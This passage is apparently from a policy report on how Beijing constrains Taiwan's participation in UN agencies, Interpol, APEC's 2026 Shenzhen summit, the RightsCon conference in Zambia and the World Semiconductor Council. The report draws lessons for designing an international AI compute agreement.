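Private objections to staff leave much less evidence. The United States described one kind in a 2007 diplomatic paper, which Drun and Glaser reproduce. According to the paper, Beijing had sometimes made its participation in an organization conditional on the organization and its members using names that suggest Taiwan belongs to China. The paper gives no examples, and the US government had a stake in the dispute. Still, the tactic would work particularly well with a new compute agreement, because the staff preparing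 the first meeting would badly want China to attend.

The WHO memorandum of 2005 is the only unpublished agreement on Taiwan whose terms have leaked in any detail. Drun and Glaser could not establish whether other UN agencies have signed similar ones. Kelley Currie, a former American ambassador, told them that Beijing had signed more than 20 memoranda with UN agencies on the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, and that the agencies would not show the texts to other funders or their own governing bodies. Nothing suggests that these memoranda mention Taiwan, but they show that UN agencies will sign agreements with Beijing that other members cannot read.

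### Chinese nationals in senior posts

Wu Hongbo, a former UN under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs, told Chinese state television in 2018 that Chinese officials at the UN "will undoubtedly defend our country's interests" where sovereignty and security are concerned. Beijing treats Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty, so the remark is hard to reconcile with Article 100 of the UN Charter, which bars UN staff from taking instructions from any government.

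The clearest alleged case is the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. According to the State Department account in Schaefer's paper, the union changed its existing references to "Taiwan" to "Taiwan, China" or "Taiwan, Province of China" between 2015 and 2022, when Zhao Houlin of China was its secretary-general. The changes would be in Beijing's interest, but the account cites no instruction from Zhao or Beijing, and the UN itself uses "Taiwan, Province of China". Staff could have made the changes to match UN usage, though this would not explain why they altered old references.

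Interpol is often cited as a similar case, because Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice minister of public security, was its president from 2016 until Beijing arrested him in 2018. After the arrest, his ministry said, "It is absolutely not allowed to make decisions without authorization" (quoted in Lam and Fung). Other Chinese officials abroad probably took this as a warning. But Taiwan had left Interpol long before Meng's presidency, in 1984, the year Beijing joined. It had remained a member for 13 years after losing its UN seat. Beijing's entry therefore mattered far more than having a Chinese president, and Interpol's member countries, not its staff, decided on that entry.

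China has relatively few employees in the UN system. It had 1,384 according to UN figures released in late 2021, or 1.2 percent of the total, compared with 5,459 from the United States and 1,433 from Mali, the South China Morning Post reported in *China-West tensions raise questions about limits of Beijing’s influence*. More recently, Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, said in Devex's *China ramps up push for more UN jobs* that China was still underrepresented, particularly at staff level.

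Two studies by the same pair of researchers look at senior posts:

- Fung and Lam (2021), in *Staffing the United Nations*, used several decades of UN staffing data. Among the Security Council's permanent members and the countries that aspire to join them, only Russia held fewer executive posts than China. China had made "modest, targeted gains", but had never led an agency that deals with international security.
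- In their working paper, Lam and Fung compared countries' votes in the General Assembly with the nationality of people in UN leadership posts. Countries that voted more like China gained more posts. The researchers then compared the annual reports of 54 UN bodies with Chinese government texts. Bodies with more leaders from China, or from countries that vote like it, used more of Beijing's own terms, such as "Belt and Road Initiative".

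The second study suggests that Beijing can gain influence through other countries' nationals, which a count of Chinese staff would miss. But its results are correlations, and they could partly reflect developing countries' tendency to vote with China and also press for a larger share of UN posts for their own reasons. Neither study measures how an organization treats Taiwan. *People's Republic of China (PRC) Representation in International Organizations* (2026), a regularly updated list from the USCC, a US congressional commission, doesn't measure this either. It identifies Chinese nationals on boards and in senior management who have an opportunity to help Beijing, but doesn't show whether they have used it.

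### Money and entry rules

Beijing's money seems to influence secretariats mainly through the governments that choose their leaders. Qu Dongyu of China was elected to head the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in 2019. According to press reports cited by Lam and Fung, Beijing had cancelled $78 million of Cameroon's debt so that Cameroon would withdraw its candidate, and had told supporters to photograph their ballots. Lam and Fung also observe that China gave the agency relatively little voluntary funding, so Beijing probably did not gain influence through the agency's budget.

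The newsletter Africa Confidential reported in 2021 that Beijing brought up African governments' outstanding debts when they hesitated to oppose Taiwan's bids to observe at WHO (cited in Drun and Glaser). This is one publication's account of private conversations, but if accurate, it would help explain why those bids attract so few votes.

Evidence of Beijing's involvement is weakest for the rules on entering UN buildings. The professor whom UN staff turned away in Geneva in June 2017 said they showed her internal guidelines that accepted a Taiwanese passport with a travel permit issued by Beijing, but not with a Taiwanese identity card. In October 2018, UN headquarters in New York refused entry to a journalist who had both the passport and the permit, because he lacked a PRC passport. If Beijing had dictated the rules, the two offices would probably have applied the same ones. It seems more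 likely that staff were interpreting vague legal advice.

The main source for several of these cases is a report by Drun and Glaser, which Taiwan's foreign ministry helped pay for. The report is well documented, but Drun and Glaser had more reason to look for Beijing's influence than for ordinary bureaucratic confusion.

### RightsCon in Zambia

The advocacy group Access Now organizes RightsCon, a large annual conference on human rights and technology, so no UN resolution or vote of member states governs who attends. The 2026 conference was due to open in Lusaka, Zambia's capital, on 5 May, with more than 2,600 people attending in person and 1,100 online.

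Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026) gives a dated account of what went wrong:

1. On 26 April a Zambian government press release endorsed the conference.
2. On 27 April the technology ministry telephoned to say that Chinese diplomats were putting pressure on the government because Taiwanese participants planned to come.
3. On the evening of 28 April, state media announced that the government had "postponed" the event.
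4. On 29 April the ministry wrote that it needed more information about the topics, to make sure they matched Zambia's "national values".
5. Several people then told Access Now informally that the conference could go ahead if it moderated certain topics and excluded some groups, including the Taiwanese, both in person and online. Access Now refused.

Zambia did not mention Taiwan in its public explanation. A minister said security clearances for some speakers were pending, according to Human Rights Watch's *Zambia summit on human rights technology effectively canceled* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately reply to Reuters (Satter, 2026).

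Lingua Sinica's *China’s Long Arm in Lusaka* describes two sceptics. Eric Olander of the China Global South Project objected that human rights groups had blamed China without evidence. The Zambian scholar Sishuwa Sishuwa suggested that Chinese pressure was a convenient pretext for a government with domestic reasons to cancel. Just Security's *In Addition to Chinese Pressure, a Backsliding Democracy May Explain Zambia’s Decision* supports Sishuwa's suggestion. Zambia had an election due in August, and its government had been arresting critics and restricting rallies. But it also notes that Zambia owed Beijing $5.7 billion, and that a $30 million Chinese grant had paid for the conference centre.

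Access Now heard about the Chinese diplomats from a Zambian ministry, so its account is second-hand on the crucial point. The Zambian news site News Diggers published a similar story the day before Access Now's statement, citing "well-placed sources", according to Tech Policy Press' *RightsCon canceled after Zambia requires full alignment with national values*. Those sources may have been the same officials. The condition about Taiwanese participants is harder to attribute to domestic politics, because a government worried about Zambian critics before an election would gain little by keeping out visitors from Taiwan.

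Chinese diplomats therefore probably complained, but it is less certain that their complaint alone stopped the conference. If they did, Beijing went further than its published rules. It has long said that it accepts non-governmental exchanges with Taiwan, and these participants were private citizens at a private event. Beijing could raise the same objection to engineers from Taiwan at a technical workshop on chips, even if nobody there represented Taipei.

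### Are staff simply following the rules?

UN staff can plausibly argue that they exclude Taiwan without any prompting from Beijing, because they are supposed to follow both the member states' 1971 vote on China's representation and the UN lawyers' interpretation of it. In 2019, according to Focus Taiwan, ICAO's Philbin cited the agency's own 1971 resolution, which recognized Beijing's representatives as China's only legitimate ones.

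Some cases support the defence. In 2003 the UN barred Andrew Hsia, Taiwan's representative in New York, from entering its headquarters to speak about Taiwan's WHO bid. Secretary-General Kofi Annan said letting him in would violate the UN's one-China policy. Even Drun and Glaser think UN leaders' statements in those years were prompted more by Taipei's campaign for a seat than by pressure from Beijing. The passport rules also follow fairly directly from the lawyers' advice, although the UN has been more flexible elsewhere. Schaefer points out that people from Niue, a self-governing territory of New Zealand, can register for UN conferences under their own nationality.

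Taiwan's 2013 visit to ICAO is the best test of whether the secretariat follows its rules or Beijing's wishes, because the agency's 1971 resolution was the same before, during and after the visit. Beijing's wishes changed, and ICAO's decisions on both the invitation and the press passes changed with them. The rules can partly explain this, since staff who regard Taiwan as part of China may think that China's government is entitled to bring it along. But then the rules give Beijing the decision, and in 2016 it could keep Taiwan out without putting pressure on anyone, by refusing to ask for an invitation.

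The Interpol case supports the same conclusion, since the UN vote of 1971 did not end Taiwan's membership there. The RightsCon case distinguishes the two explanations more clearly, because no UN rule applied, but the evidence about what happened is weaker.

The 1971 resolution and the lawyers' opinions would not apply to a compute agreement outside the UN. Its staff might well copy UN practice anyway, as ISO does with country names, unless the founding text specified what to call Taiwan's delegates and whom to invite. The text could also require staff to publish any agreement they sign with a member government.

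## Rank, invitations and hosting: the 2026 APEC summit in Shenzhen

An agreement's founding text can specify whom its staff should invite, but the government hosting a meeting still decides who may enter. Host conditions are the terms that government sets for entry, invitations and delegates. A different APEC member hosts each year, and in 2026 it was China. Taiwan was already a full member under a name Beijing had accepted, so the year is a good test of how much a hostile government can change by hosting alone.

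### What the 1991 memorandum allows

China, Taiwan and Hong Kong joined APEC together in 1991, on terms that South Korea brokered. A Hong Kong negotiator's report in the FCO Hong Kong Department's *Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) 1991* (1991) describes the last round of talks, in which Korean officials shuttled between three delegations in separate rooms of a Seoul hotel. Beijing and Taipei disagreed about Taiwan's name and the rank of its delegates. Beijing wanted nobody from Taiwan's foreign ministry to attend.

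Under the Korean compromise, any Taiwanese official except the foreign minister and vice foreign minister could lead the delegation. Foreign ministry staff at the rank of director-general or below could also attend and use their titles. Both sides accepted at the last minute in August, and in October each signed a separate memorandum with South Korea, according to the Taipei Times.

This limit is slightly looser than the one in the WHO memorandum, which excludes directors-general. *2025 APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting delegation press conference* (Taiwan's Presidential Office, 2025) shows who can attend in practice. Taiwan's delegation to the 2025 summit in South Korea included two ministers without portfolio, an adviser to the National Security Council and Jonathan Sun, a foreign ministry director-general.

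Taiwan's president has never attended an APEC leaders' meeting because Beijing objects. Taiwan normally sends an envoy instead, usually a former official or a business executive. The president's exclusion rests on custom rather than on the 1991 compromise, which predates the first leaders' meeting in 1993.

Beijing and Taipei also disagree about what the memoranda say on one China. Taipei's foreign ministry says the memorandum Taiwan signed does not mention the one-China principle and lets Taiwan take part on an equal basis. Taiwan News reports that in the memorandum China signed, APEC was only "taking note of" Beijing's claim. If that is right, the memorandum records Beijing's principle but does not show that APEC accepted it. The joint statement of the first ministerial meeting after the three joined (APEC, 1991) lists the members alphabetically and puts "Chinese Taipei" under T, between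 Singapore and Thailand and away from the "People's Republic of China".

### What Beijing promised in 2024

Beijing offered to host the 2026 summit shortly before APEC's leaders met in Peru in November 2024. A Taiwanese national security official told the Taipei Times that many members had concerns and complained of too little consultation. Taipei pointed to legal guidelines Beijing had issued that June, which allow the death penalty for "die-hard" advocates of Taiwan independence, and argued that Beijing could use them against visiting officials from other APEC members as well as Taiwan.

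APEC decides by consensus, so Taiwan could have withheld its agreement. Beijing gave written assurances, and the members accepted its offer.

Accounts of those assurances differ. A year later, the Taipei Times reported, Taipei's foreign ministry said that Beijing had guaranteed in writing that all participants would be personally safe and could enter and leave smoothly. The ministry attributed the promise of equal participation to the joint statements of APEC's 2024 and 2025 ministerial meetings, which Beijing and all the other members had supported. Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung combined the two promises, saying that the written commitment itself covered equal participation. The US State Department's account was closer to Lin's. It said that Beijing had affirmed APEC's rules and practice in its offer to host, and that these require "full and equal participation".

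The difference matters because a guarantee of safety protects the delegates whom a host admits, but doesn't oblige it to admit any particular minister.

### The conditions of November 2025

In early November 2025, just after the summit in South Korea, China's foreign ministry told Reuters that there would be "no issue with all parties participating smoothly" in Shenzhen. It added that the key to Taiwan's participation was complying with the one-China principle and the APEC memorandum, "rather than any safety issues". Lin responded that Beijing had "added a lot of conditions" and broken its commitment (Blanchard, 2025, *Taiwan says China has added conditions to its attendance at APEC summit*). Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning then called the principle, the memorandum and established practice "the political prerequisite" for Taiwan's involvement (OODA Loop, 2025, *Taiwan can join Apec summit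 if it sticks to one-China principle*).

"A lot" seems an exaggeration. The only new demand Lin identified was the one-China principle, which he also called an "extra condition" in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to counter China's 'extra condition' to its APEC participation* (2025). Beijing had been saying since 1993 that Taiwan's place in APEC depended on that principle. Lin's complaint is stronger if one compares the statement with the assurances about safety and access that Beijing had used a year earlier to win the other members' agreement. Beijing stated the political condition prominently only after it had the hosting rights.

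Lin also said that APEC could take no decision without Taiwan's approval. That was true, but the veto was most useful before the members accepted Beijing's offer to host, which required an APEC decision. It gave Taipei little protection afterwards, because issuing visas and sending invitations do not require one.

### Which ministers Beijing admitted

For several months the conditions made little visible difference. Taiwan Today (2025) reported that Sun went to Shenzhen in December 2025 for a meeting of senior officials and signed an agreement to donate $650,000 to the APEC Secretariat. By May 2026 Taiwanese delegates had attended several rounds of meetings in China. Another foreign ministry official said the delegates had not been treated in a way that downgraded Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *Gov't says Taiwan a full APEC member, blasts TAO's 'one-China' remark* (2026).

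Later that month Yang Jen-ni, a minister without portfolio, led Taiwan's delegation to the trade ministers' meeting in Suzhou as "Chinese Taipei". Two months earlier, Yang had been unable to attend a WTO conference because of Cameroon's paperwork. Analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post's *How Taiwan's Apec attendance could test Beijing's cross-strait pragmatism* saw the Suzhou visit as a sign that both sides wanted to keep a workable status quo in APEC. Taiwan also set up APEC's first healthcare sub-fund in late May, although a Taiwanese diplomat said Beijing had obstructed it for months (Focus Taiwan's *China delayed Taiwan's 1st major APEC fund in 10 years* (2026)).

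In September Beijing barred Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, from a meeting of ministers for small and medium-sized businesses in Guangzhou. A Taiwanese official said Beijing had cited political reasons, according to Webindia123's *Taiwan flags improper treatment by China during APEC meetings* (2026), which relays a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency. The meeting went ahead on 4 September and produced a chair's statement and a "Guangzhou Initiative", which includes helping small firms use AI, according to Xinhua's *제32차 APEC 중소기업 장관회의 개최…'광저우 이니셔티브' 발표* (2026).

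Sixteen days later Taiwan's labour minister, Hung Sun-han, left for an APEC meeting in Nanjing. He said there was no "downgrading" and that Taiwan had the same rights as other members (Focus Taiwan, *Labor minister says no 'downgrading' at China APEC meeting*, 2026). Reuters called him the first minister in Lai's government to visit China (AsiaOne, *Taiwan minister says he was not 'belittled' on rare trip to China*, 2026), presumably not counting Yang, who has a minister's rank but no ministry.

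The 1991 limits on rank can't explain why Beijing admitted Hung and refused Kung, since they exclude neither. Beijing may have objected to Kung personally, or to the economics ministry, or it may have relented after Taipei protested. Whatever the reason, refusing Kung is a worrying precedent for a compute agreement, because the economics ministry handles export licences for Taiwan's chips and its minister is one of the people such an agreement would most need to include. Nothing suggests that Beijing had chips in mind in September, but it has shown that it can admit Taiwan to a series of meetings and still exclude one official.

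### The emailed invitation

On 2 November, Lin confirmed that Taiwan's invitation to the leaders' meeting had come by email. He said Taipei had protested but would not give up its right to attend, 謝 (2026) reported for Taiwan's public broadcaster in *中國以電郵邀台出席APEC峰會 外交部表達嚴正抗議*. Taipei had asked Beijing to follow the arrangements of 2014, when an official delivered the invitation in person.

The Taiwanese policy researcher 魯 (2026), in *【觀點】一封電郵寄達的APEC邀請函*, checked the complaint against APEC's guidelines for hosts and found it only partly convincing:

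- The guidelines do not require anyone to deliver an invitation by hand. They treat the letter from the host's leader as a formality, since the leaders already expect to attend.
- Hosts should in principle send formal invitations to all members at least eight weeks ahead, which in this case meant by 23 September. An email that arrived later, with no earlier invitation, might have broken this rule.
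- The email used the name "Chinese Taipei". Some early news reports said that Beijing had downgraded the name, but Lin said that they were wrong.
- If every member received an email, Taiwan had no grounds to complain of unequal treatment. Taiwan's premier, Cho Jung-tai, said that he did not know how the others had received theirs.

On this evidence, Beijing was probably discourteous, but nobody had shown that it broke a rule. However, the complaint may have involved more than the email. After the summit, a member of Taiwan's delegation said the invitation's format had also fallen short of expectations, without explaining how.

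China had hosted APEC twice before. The details below come mostly from 魯 and from 林 (2026), in *中國只發email邀請 卓榮泰：不輕言放棄出席APEC*:

| | Shanghai, 2001 | Beijing, 2014 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **President in Taipei** | Chen Shui-bian (DPP) | Ma Ying-jeou (KMT) | Lai Ching-te (DPP) |
| **Invitation** | Fax | Gong Qinggai, a deputy head of Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, handed it to Taipei's minister for mainland affairs | Email |
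| **Taipei's first choice to attend** | Li Yuan-zu, a former vice president | Ma himself | Stan Shih, founder of the computer maker Acer |
| **Beijing's response** | Refused, and insisted on an economic official | Refused Ma | Let Shih attend |
| **Outcome** | Taiwan stayed away | Former vice president Vincent Siew attended and met Xi Jinping | Shih attended |

Beijing refused one former vice president in 2001 and received another in 2014, so rank alone was not its objection. Relations with Taipei were much better in 2014, when Ma's government accepted the 1992 Consensus. During that period Beijing also agreed, after talks, to Taipei's request that an official of at least vice-ministerial rank deliver the invitation by hand. In 2026 Taipei was therefore asking Beijing to repeat a concession it had made to a friendlier government.

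Even under Ma, when Taipei had a friendlier government, Beijing would not let Taiwan's president attend. It argued that APEC was not a suitable place for leaders from the two sides to meet. This seems to be Beijing's firmest limit on rank in APEC.

### The written guarantee and Shih's visit

The Presidential Office named Shih as envoy on 11 November, a week before the summit. Shih, a businessman who had done the same job in Sydney in 2007, was a safe choice. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026), says that Taipei also called for a written guarantee of equal treatment. In the original statement, according to 謝's *總統府宣布：施振榮代表出席2026年APEC經濟領袖會議* (2026), the office's spokesperson, Karen Kuo, instead hoped that Beijing would honour its duties as host and its "written guarantee", which sounds like the one from 2024. Taipei may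 well have asked for a new one too, since Reuters' *Taiwan's APEC envoy says he will speak with other members* (2026) also reports a demand for written guarantees that Beijing would not belittle Taiwan's attendance.

Beijing's public reply that night contained no new guarantee. The foreign ministry repeated that it handled the "Taiwan region's" participation under the one-China principle and the rules and customs of the APEC memoranda. It said that if Taiwan followed these, its representatives could "attend meetings as normal". A year earlier it had written "Chinese Taipei". The change may mean little, but it shows that a host can use the agreed name in an official invitation and a different one in its press statements.

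Shih flew to Shenzhen on 18 November, saying that Taiwan would "go with a smile", and returned the next day. The 21 member economies adopted the summit's documents, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026).

Getting Shih to the summit took a great deal of work. Taipei and Beijing held 17 rounds of talks between November 2024 and the end of the summit. Over the year, more than 400 Taiwanese delegates from over 25 ministries and agencies went to China for APEC meetings. Because Taiwan has no officials stationed in China, its team had to plan everything from Taipei, a delegation member said in 三立新聞網's *新聞幕後／爭平等尊嚴參與！兩岸為APEC磋商17次 認邀請函爭議屬特例* (2026).

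The 17 rounds are perhaps the most surprising part of the case, because Beijing refuses to talk to Lai and the two sides cut off official communication in 2016. That same year, Beijing flatly rejected Taipei's approach about the civil aviation assembly. Taiwan was not a member of that organization, but it is a member of APEC, so its officials and Beijing's had practical matters to settle whether or not their governments were on speaking terms. A compute agreement that included Taiwan could create a similar channel, which would be useful if a chip count ever looked wrong.

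### Two explanations of the same attendance

Beijing says Taiwan's participation is based on the one-China principle, the memorandum and established practice. Its Taiwan Affairs Office gave the same three grounds when reporters asked about the email (Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026)). Taipei says Taiwan takes part as an equal member under its own memorandum, and that its participation has nothing to do with the one-China principle.

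Beijing can say that Shih attended because Taiwan met its conditions, and Taipei can say that Taiwan took part without accepting them. Beijing admitted Shih even though Lai had not endorsed the one-China principle before the summit. Over the same principle, Beijing has refused to let Taiwan observe the World Health Assembly since 2017. It seems to have accepted the agreed name and an inoffensive envoy as sufficient compliance in APEC, probably because Taiwan is a full member there.

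The phrase "established practice" could cause Taipei more trouble later, because hosts help establish the practice. If China hosts again and sends another email, it can cite 2026 as precedent. Taipei's delegation tried to prevent this by calling Beijing's conduct a "special case" that set no precedent. Beijing made a similar statement in 1993, when it said Taiwan's membership of APEC was no model for other organizations. Such statements record an objection but don't stop the other side from repeating what it did.

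### What the host could change

Beijing changed how Taiwan received its invitation, kept one minister out of one meeting and publicly attached a political condition to Taiwan's attendance, all without amending any APEC text. Taiwan kept its membership, its name in meetings and its right to send an envoy, and foreign ministry officials of Sun's rank could still attend.

Beijing had strong reasons to stop there. It had given assurances to all the members, and the United States had publicly insisted on Taiwan's full participation. President Trump was also due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and a dispute over Taiwan's absence would have spoiled the occasion. These considerations would restrain the host of an obscure technical meeting less. Cameroon, which has no claim to Taiwan, did more to hinder Taiwan's attendance at the WTO that year than Beijing did at APEC.

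A compute agreement that rotated its meetings would face this problem whenever an unfriendly government was due to host. Its members could instead meet in a fixed, neutral place. If they preferred to rotate, they would do better to settle entry terms before approving each host, and to name the offices whose officials the host must admit. Beijing's 2024 assurances, as Taipei's foreign ministry described them, covered delegates' safety and their passage through the airport but did not mention the economics minister.

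## Chip and commodity arrangements that include both China and Taiwan

Semiconductor companies from China and Taiwan meet every year in the World Semiconductor Council (WSC), which brings together six national and regional industry associations. The council sends its recommendations to the Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS), a parallel annual forum where officials from the two governments meet. Beijing has taken part in both alongside Taiwan for about twenty years, which shows that it will accept Taiwan's participation in this kind of forum on chips. Neither forum limits or tracks AI chips.

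### How Taiwan got in first

Both forums grew out of a trade dispute between the United States and Japan. The two governments signed chip agreements in 1986, 1991 and 1996, and under the third they set up one forum for governments and another for industry. In *參加政府與世界半導體協會（ＷＳＣ）代表年度聯席會議出國報告* (2001), the Taiwanese trade officials 吳, 黃 and 陳 describe how Taiwan pressed for a place in both forums.

At its second annual meeting, the council offered associate membership in 1999 to the industry associations of Taiwan and China, according to Semiconductor Digest's *WSC opens membership to Taiwan and China* (1998). Their governments had to formally commit to abolishing semiconductor tariffs, and each association had to work with its government to support the council's activities. Neither association had to wait for the other, whereas at the WTO Taiwan had to let China join first.

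Taiwan's association applied quickly, and the council's steering committee approved it in September 1998. The association attended its first full meeting in Italy the following April. Taiwanese officials had been attending the government forum since January 1998. In June 1999 the United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Union replaced that forum with a new arrangement, announced in a joint statement, and Taipei joined as soon as it took effect.

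The US Trade Representative's page *Semiconductors* describes Chinese Taipei and China as the fifth and sixth "parties" to this arrangement. "Participants" would be more accurate, since a joint statement is not a treaty. Each joined by endorsing the objectives of a text that four other governments had already issued. Beijing therefore did not have to negotiate or sign a founding document with Taipei, which probably made its later entry easier.

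The officials' meeting got its unusual name in Seoul in June 2000, when the European Union insisted on keeping the word "Authorities" because the European Commission is not a government. The name suited everyone, since Beijing also happens to use that word for the government in Taipei.

### The long wait for China

At first, Taiwan's association had fewer rights than the four founding associations, which could veto decisions, host meetings and send more delegates. In May 2001 TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, who then chaired Taiwan's association, asked the council to give every member the same rights. The association heard indirectly that its American and Japanese counterparts feared that raising Taiwan's status might make it harder for China to join later.

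The council sent the question to a committee. A month later, in California, the head of Taiwan's trade bureau, Wu Wen-ya, tried to reassure American, Japanese and European officials that the council was a private body in which Taipei would not interfere, and that Taipei would welcome China's association. Taiwan had joined early, but if the association heard correctly, other members were denying it equal status to please China, which had not yet applied.

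China's association had begun talks with the council in 2001 (Liu 2006, *Group set to join world council*, China Daily), but a tax dispute soon got in the way. Beijing charged a 17 percent value-added tax on chips but refunded part of it to some domestic producers, cutting their effective rate to 3 percent. The council raised this with the governments in November 2003. Washington took the dispute to the WTO in March 2004, and Beijing dropped the refund policy that year.

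China's entry faced obstacles besides the tax. In its May 2004 joint statement from Busan, *第8回「世界半導体会議（WSC）」共同声明* (2004), the World Semiconductor Council asked governments to settle the unresolved issues over China's entry but did not name them. It promised to admit China's association without a special meeting if the association applied. A year later in Kyoto, the council welcomed the end of the tax dispute but was still waiting for China to join. Its joint statement, *第9回「世界半導体会議（WSC）」共同声明* (2005), described the Chinese government's support as indispensable.

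In May 2006 Anne Craib, an official at the American association, told Tech Monitor that the two sides were still trying to resolve "outstanding issues", but declined to describe them. She added that any new member needed its government's full support, because the council addresses its recommendations directly to governments.

Taiwan's name and status are obvious candidates for the unnamed issues, though none of these accounts identifies Taiwan as the obstacle. Beijing's 1993 rules require an understanding with the PRC organization before a Taiwanese one joins, but the Taiwanese association was already a member of the council. Another possible issue is the policy against copying chip designs that the council adopted in 2004. The council proposed that every new member's government adopt it too, which Beijing may have found unwelcome.

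The two sides signed a memorandum in Beijing on 15 June 2006. Press reports over the next day disagreed about what it meant:

- Liu wrote that it invited China's association to apply. The association's chairman expected the Chinese government to ratify the accession "very soon".
- Semiconductor Digest (2006) reported that the association had applied.
- UPI (2006) reported that China had already taken its place as a full member.

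UPI's report was probably premature, but the remaining steps cannot have taken long, because Taiwanese trade officials say China joined the government meeting that same year.

### The change of name

At some point between 2005 and 2012, the council stopped using the name of Taiwan's association and also changed how it referred to China's.

| Association | In the joint statement of May 2005 | In the joint statement of June 2026 |
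| --- | --- | --- |
| **Taiwan's** | Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association | Semiconductor Industry Association in Chinese Taipei |
| **China's** | China Semiconductor Industry Association (invited, not yet a member) | Semiconductor Industry Association in China |
| **The United States'** | Semiconductor Industry Association | Semiconductor Industry Association in the US |

The 2005 statement is in Japanese, but Design & Reuse's *World Semiconductor Council takes aim at IP protection*, an English report on the previous year's meeting, also uses the name "Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association". The World Semiconductor Council (2012) was already using the new style for both associations. In a joint statement from Xiamen, the World Semiconductor Council (2019) applied the style retroactively, listing "Chinese Taipei" among the associations that had agreed to an environmental target in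 1999, when Taiwan's association had joined under its own name.

The change took the word "Taiwan" out of the association's name. But the new style is better for Taipei than "Taipei, China" or "Taiwan, China", the only names Beijing's published rules allow for non-governmental bodies. The names of the Chinese and Taiwanese associations differ only in the place, like the Olympic committee names that Beijing rejected in 1979. But all six associations have names of this form, so the two do not stand out as a pair. The word "in" also helps, because it gives an association's location without identifying the state it belongs to.

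The council's statements, the press reports and the Taiwanese officials' accounts do not explain how the associations agreed on the change. The only clue is that the council amended its founding agreement on 19 May 2005, the day of the Kyoto meeting at which it renewed its invitation to China's association. The council may have meant the amendment to clear the way for China, and the amendment could have covered names, equal rights or both. But the council's statement from Kyoto that day still used the old name, so the amendment does not establish how the change was agreed.

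Taiwan seems to have gained the right to host World Semiconductor Council meetings. The council met there in May 2008, according to Lien's *World Semiconductor Council reaches consensus on range of issues*, and again in May 2014. The Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors recorded the location of the second meeting in its *Chairman's Summary* (2014) as "Taipei, Chinese Taipei", a clumsy phrase that everyone could apparently accept.

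### Two decades at the same table

China's association has hosted the council several times. Mark Liu of TSMC headed the Taiwanese delegation in Xiamen in 2019. Shan-Chieh Chien of UMC, another Taiwanese chipmaker, headed it in Qingdao in 2025, according to the World Semiconductor Council's *WSC Joint Statement* (2025). The DPP governed Taiwan both times. This fits Beijing's long-standing tolerance of non-governmental exchanges, although the RightsCon case suggests that this tolerance does not cover every private gathering.

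The government meeting, GAMS, is stronger evidence because Taiwan sends officials. Beijing's policy papers do not list GAMS among the special cases, such as APEC, in which it accepts Taiwan, but Beijing has attended anyway. Beijing may find it easier to make exceptions for meetings that get little attention.

The Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS) met in San Francisco in October 2015 without China. The Chinese delegates had not received American visas, according to a Taiwanese trip report, *參加第16屆政府間半導體會議（GAMS）出國報告* (陳, 黃 and colleagues, 2015). The other five delegations went ahead and approved the usual *Chairman’s Summary* (GAMS, 2015). A host's entry rules can therefore exclude Beijing as well as Taipei, so Beijing might have some interest in neutral rules on visas.

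The Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors (GAMS) has also given the two governments a place to talk. Taiwan's delegation met bilaterally with mainland China's at the October 2019 session in Honolulu, according to *參加第20屆政府間半導體會議（GAMS）出國報告* (倪, 鄭 and colleagues, 2019). The 17 rounds of talks over the Shenzhen summit were therefore not the only contact between the two governments since Beijing cut off official communication in 2016.

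The rank of Taiwan's delegates may have fallen. The trade bureau's director-general led the delegation in 2001, before China joined, but the bureau's lower-ranking chief secretary led it in 2015 and 2019. The WHO memorandum similarly requires Taiwanese experts to rank below director-general. But three meetings are too few to establish a rule, and the bureau may have had its own reasons for sending someone more junior.

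The two forums have also survived the contest over advanced chips. On 18 October 2022, eleven days after Washington announced sweeping controls on chip exports to China, Alan Wolff, who had recently been a deputy director-general of the WTO, addressed officials and companies from all six members in Nagano, Japan (Wolff, 2022, *International Cooperation in the Semiconductor Sector*).

The World Semiconductor Council held its thirtieth meeting in Geneva on 11 June 2026. Li Wei of China Key System led the Chinese delegation, Cliff Hou of TSMC led the Taiwanese one, and Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, led the American one (World Semiconductor Council, 2026). The associations regretted that the WTO's conference in Cameroon had let a ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions expire, and asked the six governments to work on restoring it. Those governments included Taipei, which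 had missed the conference because of its delegates' visas. China's association is due to host the next meeting in Shanghai in May 2027.

### What the forums can decide

The associations can approve joint projects and make recommendations, which the officials then discuss. Neither forum can fine a member, inspect a factory or force a government to change its policy. In the tax dispute of 2003 and 2004, the council complained and the officials talked to Beijing, but Washington had to use the WTO to bring a case.

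The council's best results have come from voluntary targets. In 1999 its members promised to cut their emissions of perfluorocompounds, a group of potent greenhouse gases used in chipmaking, by at least 10 percent by the end of 2010. They cut them by 32 percent. Their next target was a 30 percent cut in emissions per area of silicon by 2020, but by 2018 the figure had fallen by only 18 percent and was higher than the year before.

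These reports show that chipmakers in China and Taiwan will give production-related data to a common body. But the council publishes the emissions only as a combined total for all six associations, and the officials were still urging independent verification in 2014. Only five of the six associations have contributed the latest safety figures, and the council does not name the missing one. A chip registry would need figures for individual factories and buyers, which companies guard far more closely.

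Subsidies have been harder for the forums to handle, because each government wants to see the others' support programmes more than it wants to reveal its own. In 2014 the associations could not agree on how members should consult each other about subsidies. The governments adopted guidelines in 2017, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Agreement on Regional Support Guidelines Headlines Meeting of Global Semiconductor Industry, Governments*. They have since reviewed 42 support programmes in two rounds and looked at another 12 in a third.

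By June 2026 this work had stalled. The governments disagreed about what counts as a support programme and had not planned a workshop on the subject for their October meeting in Sapporo. The council could only ask them for guidance. It also avoided export controls, the most contentious issue for AI chips. None of the headings in its Geneva statement deals with them.

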